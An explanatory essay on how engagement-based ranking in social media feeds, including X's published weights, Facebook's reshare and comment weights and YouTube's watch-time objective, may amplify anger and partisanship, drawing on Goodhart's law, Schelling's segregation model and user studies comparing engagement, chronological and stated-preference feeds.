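# How simple optimisation goals in social media produce polarisation and rigid categories

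## Goals, feeds and effects that nobody programmed

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok carry far more posts than anyone could look at. Software called a recommender system therefore chooses and orders the posts each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. Engineers build it to optimise for something they can count, such as clicks, replies or minutes of viewing. Critics blame these systems for dividing people politically and fixing them in rigid categories. Nobody programs either outcome, so supporting the criticism requires explaining how a narrow goal could produce these effects and providing evidence that it does.

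### Objectives and proxies

The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram worked this way until 2016. By then, according to the company, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. An engagement-based feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that chronological order is also an algorithm, and not a neutral one, because accounts that already reach many people tend to reach still more. Researchers say that a feed amplifies a kind of content if it shows that content more often than a stated baseline would. Despite its bias, the chronological feed is the usual baseline.

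An objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to maximise. If five of every hundred people who see one headline click on it, and eight of every hundred who see another do, a system with clicks as its objective places the second headline higher. That headline may have won its extra clicks by being better reported, funnier or more insulting to somebody, but the system ranks it the same way because it counts only clicks. Platforms add many adjustments around this core. But very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the design, as Narayanan stresses; the software mostly finds patterns in records of behaviour.

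A social media company ultimately wants advertising revenue, users who are still there next year, and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help it decide which post to show someone right now, because nobody can trace the effect of a single post on whether that person stays for a year. Engagement, such as clicks, can be measured within seconds for every post, so platforms use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. They could rely more on stated preferences, which are what users say they value or want to see, but data on these is scarce. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on what people watched because they had orders of magnitude more of that data than of ratings and survey replies.

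Substituting a simple measure for the real goal can go wrong quickly. Before 2012 YouTube optimised for click rate, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site until the company switched to expected watch time. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

This problem is generally known as Goodhart's law. When somebody optimises a measure hard, it stops tracking the thing it stood for. Davies, in the essays *goodhart as epistemologist* and *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, credits the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than to Goodhart. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once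 pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The money supply had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until policymakers tried to use it to steer the economy. Davies reads the law as applying to proxies, not to targets in general. A thermostat, for example, both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure because it is the thing the thermostat is meant to control.

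The amount of damage depends on how the proxy diverges from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens, which could each apply to feeds. First, selecting the highest scores also selects for luck, so the top video owes its rank partly to quality and partly to a lucky thumbnail. Second, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Six hours of viewing may not indicate enjoyment even if one hour does. Third, the platform's own intervention can break the link, as when autoplay adds watch time without adding pleasure. Fourth, people with their own goals can exploit the measure, as clickbait makers did.

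Whether optimising a measure does harm depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If ξ has a power-law distribution, in which huge values are rare but far from negligible, and its tail is thicker than that of G, then among the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. This happens because extreme optimisation pushes G towards whatever values make enormous discrepancies most likely. In a feed, if the worst posts have the most inflated scores, they fill the top of the list. Engagement is certainly very uneven. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. The harmful case is therefore conceivable for feeds but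 not established, because some of the unevenness could reflect real differences in how much people value the videos.

### Schelling's segregation model

Goodhart's law explains how a system can miss its goal, but not how thousands of small decisions could add up to a divided public. The idea of an emergent effect helps explain this. An emergent effect is a pattern in a whole system that arises from many interactions and that no part of the system aims at. The standard example, which predates social media, is Schelling's (1971) *Dynamic Models of Segregation*. It models people who care only moderately about who lives next to them. Everyone belongs to one of two groups and wants at least half of his neighbours to come from his own. Anyone who has fewer moves to the nearest spot where he would have enough, squeezing in between two others. Nobody anticipates what the rest will do.

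A row of ten people is enough to try this. Each person's neighbours are the two nearest people on each side (people near the ends have fewer), and the discontented people take turns from left to right.

| Stage | Row | Who is discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X X X O X O O X O O | 4th, 5th and 8th |
| After one move | X X X X O O O X O O | 8th |
| After two moves | X X X X X O O O O O | nobody |

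The fourth in the row, an O, has only one O among his four neighbours, so he steps past the X on his right. That happens to give this X a second neighbour of his own kind, so he no longer needs to move. The X in eighth place has no X neighbours and has to pass three Os to the left before he has two. This leaves the Xs in one half of the row and the Os in the other. The share of neighbours who are of the same kind has risen from 47% to 82%, although everyone would have settled for half. Six of the ten now have no neighbour from the other group.

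Schelling used random digits to arrange 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row, representing two kinds of people. Each person had eight neighbours and wanted at least four of them to be of his own kind. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, in six solid clusters. By then 81.5% of neighbours were alike, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour of the other kind. Strictly alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, so the preferences did not require the separation that the moves produced. On a checkerboard, where the eight surrounding squares made up each person's neighbourhood, the share of like neighbours rose from roughly half to about four-fifths. Changing the order of the moves altered the details of the pattern but little else. When Schelling made one group smaller, its clusters became larger, because fewer places had enough of its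 members to start a cluster.

Schelling concluded that one can usually infer nothing about individual motives from the pattern they produce. If a social network has split into camps, that does not prove that its users or engineers wanted it to. A model that generates camps also does not prove that real camps arose in the same way. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences of income, which he thought might well matter more. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about. Later models of online communities deserve the same caution.

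### Three things that "polarisation" can mean

Studies of social media that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things. One of these is issue polarisation, the growing distance between people's positions on policy questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that in the United States, Democrats moved left on racial issues over a decade and Republicans moved right on immigration under President Biden, though the two sides still overlap on both issues.

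Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political group. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on a "feeling thermometer", then subtracting each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gap widened in American surveys from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. It widened because people cooled towards the other party without growing fonder of their own.

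Partisan sorting is the alignment of many separate beliefs and identities with party, so that knowing one helps predict the others. Suppose two parties have 50 voters each, and 25 voters in each party support a policy. Knowing a voter's party doesn't help predict her view. If all 50 supporters end up in one party, party predicts every voter's view, even though the electorate is still evenly split. Fiorina's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024) finds a similar pattern in American opinion on abortion. Overall opinion barely moved for four decades, while Democrats and Republicans, who had differed little until the early 1990s, drew apart. Bitter conflict can also occur without sorting, as in the late 1960s, when much of the American fight over Vietnam took place inside the Democratic Party.

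Sorting and real change can also happen at the same time. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal in 2025, up from 25% in 1994, and that the share of Republicans who called themselves conservative rose from 58% to 77%. Sorting doesn't explain all of this, since liberals also grew from 17% of all adults in 1992 to 28%.

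Researchers disagree about whether sorting by itself breeds hostility. Mason (2015) argued that it had increased partisan bias and anger even though the public's positions on issues had polarised much less. Her *A Cross-Cutting Calm* (2016) examined social identities. Where party lines up with religion, race and class, people can guess a good deal about someone from knowing that she is a Democrat. *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024) doubts that the feeling thermometer isolates feeling, because people who see the parties moving apart on policy have an ordinary reason to rate the other one lower. It also cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in which 17% to 20% of baseball fans said they would be upset if their child married a fan of a rival team, about the same as the share of people who objected to a son- or daughter-in-law from the Democratic Party. Some of what surveys record as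 hatred may therefore be rivalry like that between sports fans.

Many experiments report a change in thermometer scores. To compare results across different scales, researchers express them in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely answers spread. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is an effect of 0.1 s.d. This is a change in survey answers, and it may not reflect a change in how people treat one another.

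### Software, people and the two together

Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the effect of personalised recommendation that shows users content close to their beliefs, while "echo chamber" is associated with Cass Sunstein. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) notes that many writers use the terms interchangeably, and it does the same. In *The truth behind filter bubbles*, Fletcher distinguishes them by cause. A filter bubble has to come from selection by software, whereas an echo chamber can come from other processes, above all people's own choices. Someone who unfollows every account that annoys her builds an echo chamber even in a chronological feed, and different software would not help her. It would help someone who follows both sides but whose feed has stopped showing her one of them, because she is in a filter bubble. A Reuters Institute literature review, *Echo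 chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Feeds may still polarise people, since a person who sees plenty of posts from her opponents may dislike them more for it.

In practice the two are hard to separate. The feed that dropped one side may have done so because its user kept scrolling past that side's posts. If so, the system used her scrolling as data to change the feed, which then gave her different posts to scroll past. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes the data it learns from next. Narayanan argues that many disputes about social media miss this interaction. Some people say that Twitter users are too negative, while others say that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity. People also disagree about whether YouTube's algorithm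 pushes users down rabbit holes or users go there by themselves. He regards these and many other phenomena as emergent effects of people and algorithms interacting.

He gives an example from Netflix. Some Black users complained that the thumbnails they saw seemed chosen by race, including one that showed two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask its users about race. Both could be right, because race shapes what people watch to some degree. Software that looks for patterns in viewing can therefore reconstruct something like a racial category without engineers programming one or viewers stating their race.

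The claim that users and software together cause polarisation can become impossible to disprove unless researchers can estimate how much each contributes. They can test the software's effect by changing users' feeds. They can switch users to a chronological feed or rerank an existing one, which means changing the order or selection of posts, often through a browser extension. They can also try another goal, such as bridging, which favours content valued by people on both sides of a divide. These trials estimate how a ranking affects users with the habits they already have. Narayanan argues that more data cannot remove a limitation of comparing groups of users, which is that it assumes each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. A harm to a whole society also affects the comparison group and people who have never opened the app.

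## How a feed turns a goal into a ranking

To pursue a goal such as more replies or longer viewing, a platform has to decide which of several thousand posts should come first on one person's phone. Twitter did this in three stages. It gathered candidate posts, ranked them with a machine learning model, and filtered the result, according to the company's outline, quoted in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). The large platforms' systems are far more alike than different, according to Narayanan, so one can serve as a guide to the rest. X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest to follow, because in August 2026 it released the code and many of the settings behind its main feed, "For You".

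### Gathering candidates and predicting actions

When a user opens the For You feed, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts they follow. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from other accounts. Phoenix narrows millions of possible posts to a small selection, as Antipov explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the same code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts. This first selection has to be fast, but it can be rough because it doesn't have to rank the posts.

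Phoenix then goes through the pool again in more detail. For each post, it estimates the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including amounts such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. X says the model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and that it is based on the company's own Grok.

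Such predictions rest on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Most of the evidence is behavioural. Two users count as similar if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts count as similar if many of the same users have engaged with them. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of what she is shown, leaves a record of her reactions to more than half a million videos. A post's content matters most when nobody has reacted to it yet.

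Even with all that data, the predictions are not very good for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Across many users, the systems are better at identifying posts that many people will respond to and at matching niche posts to the minority who want them.

### The scoring formula

To put posts in order, the system has to turn many predictions into one number. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

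score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The model learns the probabilities from data, while people choose the weights. Suppose a user could see a photo of a friend's new dog (post A) or a complaint about a politician (post B), and the system predicts only likes and replies. The probabilities here are higher than most real ones to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

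| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Predicted probability of a reply | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Score if a like and a reply both weigh 1 | 0.102 | 0.06 |
| Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply weighs 15 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The dog comes first with equal weights, but raising the reply weight to 15 puts the politician first by a wide margin, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.5, where B's advantage in replies (0.028 × 2.5) equals A's advantage in likes (0.07). Doubling both weights would not change the order, because it depends only on their ratio. The formula also treats furious and friendly replies the same unless engineers add a separate prediction to distinguish them.

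### Adjusting and filtering the list

X adjusts the scores before showing the feed. It cuts scores by 25% for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts she does. If one author has several posts in the pool, the first keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Without a rule like this, a user who often replies to one account would find her feed full of its posts. X can also lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. A further step adds variety by penalising posts that are too similar to others already chosen.

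These corrections matter because Phoenix scores each post without comparing it to the other candidates. It can give high scores to thirty angry posts about the same event, and only the later steps can thin them out.

Some filters run before the scoring and remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. Others run afterwards and remove spam, malicious links and offensive material. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X picks 50 posts and shows 35, so that it can drop some without leaving gaps. X applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the user follows, so an author's followers may still see a post that has vanished from strangers' feeds. Finally, the software inserts advertisements and may move ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears next to something unsuitable.

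### Watch time at YouTube and completed videos at TikTok

When YouTube's system switched from predicting clicks to predicting watch time, clickbait lost its advantage unless it also kept people watching. A recommendation that the user ignores counts as zero minutes, and one that she clicks and abandons after a minute counts as one. For example, eight of every hundred people might click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and watch for one minute on average, while five of every hundred click on a plainer one and watch for six. A system built to maximise clicks would favour the lurid video, but one built to maximise watch time would favour the plainer one, which averages 0.30 minutes of viewing each time YouTube shows it, against 0.08 for the lurid one.

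TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and playing time, and its documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal. This favours short videos, because a ten-second clip is easy to finish even though it can add at most ten seconds to a viewer's watch time. Narayanan suspects that this is one reason why videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company lifted its limit on length. Writing in 2023, he also warned that outsiders knew less about TikTok's system than about those of the other big platforms.

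Netflix started with stated preferences. In 2006 it offered a million dollars for a better way to predict the one-to-five ratings its customers would give films. It later adopted a more complicated objective.

### Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions"

In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which engineers had written by hand. It ranked items by the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age, favouring photos over plain text and newer items over older ones. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. In 2018 Facebook gave the new system a metric called "Meaningful Social Interactions", saying it aimed to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands.

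Narayanan pieced the metric together from Facebook's public statements and from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. It is a weighted sum of the kind shown above, covering likes, other reactions, comments and reshares, which Facebook then adjusted for closeness to the poster. Narayanan reads the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to favour friends even where this reduced engagement in the short term, in the hope of more satisfied users later. If people engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would learn this without the adjustment.

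Facebook changed its ranking to bring friends closer together, but the weights it used gave more reach to posts that provoked outrage. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, presumably so that Facebook could find posts that might go viral and push them further. In 2019 its staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5, a change large enough to reverse the order of some posts. Suppose users like post C with a probability of 0.10 and reshare it with a probability of 0.001, while the probabilities for post D are 0.05 and 0.01. D scores higher with the 2018 weight, by 0.35 to 0.13, but C scores higher with the 2020 weight, by 0.10 to 0.065.

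Comments kept a high weight, far above that of any other interaction. Narayanan thinks this second change may have backfired too, because divisive posts reliably draw comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can know without more documents. The leak is good evidence of what Facebook's engineers chose and what later worried them, but weaker evidence of how much division their choice caused, because much else about the platform and its users was changing at the same time.

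### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter first published part of its ranking code in 2023, and readers gave contradictory accounts of how it weighted likes, retweets and replies. One account, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, reported that a like boosted a post 30-fold, a retweet 20-fold and a reply hardly at all. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cited a documentation file with nearly the opposite order, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter changed this file once soon after the release. The list that PostEverywhere, a software vendor, cites from April 2023 gives replies a weight of 13.5.

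The release of 13 August 2026 made X's public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not in the published summaries |
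| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Quoting the post, or sending it in a private message | not listed | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 (not interested), −58.8 (mute), −31.2 (block) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

These weights apply to actions, not to topics or opinions, but they still affect which posts rank highest. At the 2023 weights, the complaint about the politician scores 0.42 and the dog post 0.077. At the August 2026 weights, they score 0.165 and 0.06. X has reduced the advantage of posts that attract replies, but a reply still weighs ten times as much as a like, and the dog post would rank higher only if that ratio fell below 2.5.

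People misread the large negative weights. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes, so X's developers added a correction the day after the release. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have any influence. If the complaint about the politician has a typical risk of being reported, at most 0.00003, the penalty lowers its score by about 0.007 and it still ranks above the dog. It would rank below the dog only if the predicted risk rose above roughly one in 2,200, about fifteen times as high.

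Social Media Today concluded from the penalties that divisive posting had become risky, but it also noted that the penalties are personal to each viewer, which weakens that conclusion. A post that enrages half of its audience and delights the other half can rank low for people likely to report it and still rank near the top for people likely to join in. However, X's developers say that a report also affects recommendations to people who behave similarly.

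The company keeps adjusting the weights. In July 2026 it raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who also follow her. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that without this change, replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). The increase applies only to the reply term, so it adds little to a post's score when the predicted chance of her replying is low.

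Mick tracks each new version of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By early December he put the penalty for "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. The weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times a like to about 79, although Mick presents it as tougher. X has also built labels for posts that try to attract replies. A labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, so the complaint about the politician would score 0.015 and rank below the dog post. Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this was on. X has built another feature, currently switched off, that would cut a stranger's post's score by 70% if the post has more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity", so its engineers evidently suspect that some engagement is a bad sign.

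A larger change may be coming. Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), which called the effect on feeds uncertain. In August, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty.

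Outsiders can check only part of this system. X says it wants users to be able to judge whether the system is fair, but according to Social Media Today, Musk also promised regular updates to the 2023 code and didn't deliver them. When X published part of its code in January 2026, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubted that it would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role was unclear. The August release answers some of that criticism because it includes the ranking model's training code. However, X supplied only synthetic data for experiments, and the Knight First Amendment Institute piece argues that data matters much more than code. Two different models trained on the same records of behaviour will act more alike than one design trained on two sets of records. The published weights show how much X values a reply, but not which posts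 its model predicts people will reply to.

### Who chooses the weights, and what their tests miss

Employees set the weights by hand. In Narayanan's reading of the leaked documents, those at Facebook do so believing that the system should be neutral towards all content that doesn't break or nearly break the rules, and that data is a better guide to what users want than any engineer's judgment. Employees who think this way will try a change and see how users respond, rather than decide for themselves that local news deserves more room than celebrity gossip.

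The usual method is an A/B test. The company applies the change to a randomly chosen group of users and compares their behaviour with a control group's. *Producer Engagement* describes a test at Twitter in which researchers gave some users a boost and followed them for two weeks. They recorded minutes and days of activity, the number of tweets written and the engagement these users gave to others. The boosted users spent more time on the platform, which is directly relevant to advertising revenue.

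Facebook's experience in early 2021 shows how such results affect a feed's design. The company surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to tell them apart. Widely seen posts were more likely to be "bad for the world". The first version of the model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. It had a crude measure of the social good it wanted, but still gave priority to how often people used the app.

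Most social effects never produce such a conflict, because they appear too slowly for the test to detect. A user may enjoy an app and realise only after six months that it has done her no good. By then the company has made many other changes, and nobody can tell which of them drove her away. Facebook has run a few tests for a year, but it can't wait that long to test every change to a weight.

A short test on a small group also leaves out most of the reaction from people who post. Suppose a new formula doubles the reach of angry posts, and a platform tries it on 1% of users. A politician whose followers are spread evenly across the platform gains about 1% more reach from an angry post, which is too little for him to notice or change his style. Once everyone has the new formula, the same post reaches twice as many people. This gives him and his rivals a strong reason to write more angry posts,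 but only after the test has ended.

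## What engagement ranking selects, and whether users want it

Platforms treat a reply as a sign that the user wants to see similar posts, even if she replied to call the author a liar. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference. If the inference is sound, a feed full of insults at least gives users what they want. Researchers have tested it by asking users what they want and comparing their answers with what the ranking shows them.

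### A model of users who can't stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host sees the empty bowl and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, it would have been a safer guess that the guest wanted more. The paper turns this into a model of a feed. It assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong.

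Each user in the model consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. An average post is worth v to system 2 but takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each post, there is a probability q that system 2 would like another. Otherwise, any further posts are worth nothing to it. But with probability p, the post appeals to system 1 and the user automatically continues to the next one. System 2 can end the visit only after a post that does not appeal to system 1.

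The average result of a visit follows from these assumptions. The user sees 1/(1 − q) posts before system 2 has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) that she can't resist. This gives:

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table compares four versions of a feed, using invented values of q and p.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit to the user |
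|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better posts | 0.93 | 0 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| More compulsive posts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive posts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judges its feed by the length of visits would rate better posts and more compulsive ones about equally, although the compulsive ones take away most of what the user used to gain. If the platform then makes the posts slightly more compulsive, she stops visiting, because System 2 also decides whether to open the app and can foresee that a visit would now leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Engagement would have risen in every test until that point.

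Appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful in the model, because a change that makes posts more compulsive may also make them more valuable. The effects of features such as autoplay depend on the content they play. The platform therefore has to find out which kind of content it has, and it can't tell from the length of visits.

The model's most disputable assumption is that system 2 is the real person. Someone who says she wants long articles on pension reform, but reads celebrity gossip, may lack willpower, or she may be trying to impress whoever asked. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over surveys for reasons like this. However, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that considered preferences matter to some extent in practice. The study compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they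 ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but the second kind left them feeling that they had spent their time better, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets draw more engagement, but most hadn't accounted for whom people follow. Someone whose feed is full of angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by comparing two feeds for the same user at the same time.

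In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and covered the screen so that the user wouldn't see them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then went through both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet's political hostility, its author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

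| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 s.d. |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 s.d. |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 s.d. |
| Partisanship | +0.24 s.d. |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 s.d. |
| Readers' view of the opposing side | −0.17 s.d. |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 s.d. |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 s.d. |

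These figures are based on the readers' own judgements. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility, and the results were similar.

In the chronological feed, 52% of political tweets expressed anger and 38% expressed hostility to a political group. In the engagement-based feed, these shares rose to 62% and 46%. Most of the anger therefore came from the accounts that people had chosen to follow, and the ranking added to it. Users also saw more tweets from the opposing camp in the engagement-based feed (16% of political tweets, compared with 11% in the chronological one), and came away liking their opponents less. A filter bubble would have shown them fewer of these tweets.

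Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. For political tweets at least, that extra time is poor evidence that people preferred what they saw. The researchers had predicted that the engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since a company presumably keeps a ranking that brings people back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

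Milli and colleagues asked about views of the opposing side straight after each tweet, so the effect they found may not last. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). But the comparison with the chronological feed could understate what ranking does over the years, because the algorithm had already influenced that feed too. Earlier rankings had affected which accounts people discovered and followed, and perhaps what those accounts posted.

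### Ranking by stated preferences

The team used the same survey to test a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement-based feed, these ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and made readers happier.

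The result is less encouraging given which tweets were removed. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the opposing side. The fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The two feeds also didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. Giving users what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant while strengthening an echo chamber.

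This is a problem for the idea that ranking by what users prefer on reflection would end division. Agan and colleagues had found that, on Facebook, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that party differs from race and religion because people may favour their own party on reflection as well as on impulse.

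However, there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so users may have had few polite tweets from the other side to approve of. When the team broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. Breaking ties had such a large effect because users could give only three answers, so many tweets had the same score.

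Platforms already use some stated preferences. According to the same paper, a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use these predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can help retain users. Engagement still dominates ranking because survey answers remain scarce.

### Stated values and replies on X

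*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American X users said they cared about in life with the values expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. The participants were chosen to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. The study used a standard list of 19 values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and the security of society. A browser extension collected posts from each user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which shows only accounts the user follows. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values in each post.

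The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation. It is 1 if the values rank in the same order by importance to the user as by prominence in the posts, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if there is no relationship.

| Users' values compared with values in... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
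| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

For posts from followed accounts, the correlation averaged 0.302 and did not differ between the parties. People had chosen accounts that roughly shared their values. For the posts the algorithm promoted from these accounts, the correlation averaged −0.150, which is weak, but a system that served people's values should have produced a positive one. Both Democrats and Republicans noticed only part of the problem and thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

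The algorithm gave the largest boosts to posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability. Schwartz calls the favoured values "conservation", a broader category than political conservatism. Still, Epstein and colleagues consider the result consistent with earlier findings that the platform amplifies conservative content, including those of Gauthier and colleagues (2026).

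To explain the mismatch, the researchers looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after joining. Participants liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet according to Twitter's 2023 documentation, its ranking system weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A Democrat who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes could therefore lead the system to show her more of them.

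The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had usable records of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for both parties are based on about 65 replies in total, and neither correlation is far from zero. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that people were more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That goes beyond the paper's findings, because the great majority of the recorded engagement was likes and reposts, which tended to align with people's values.

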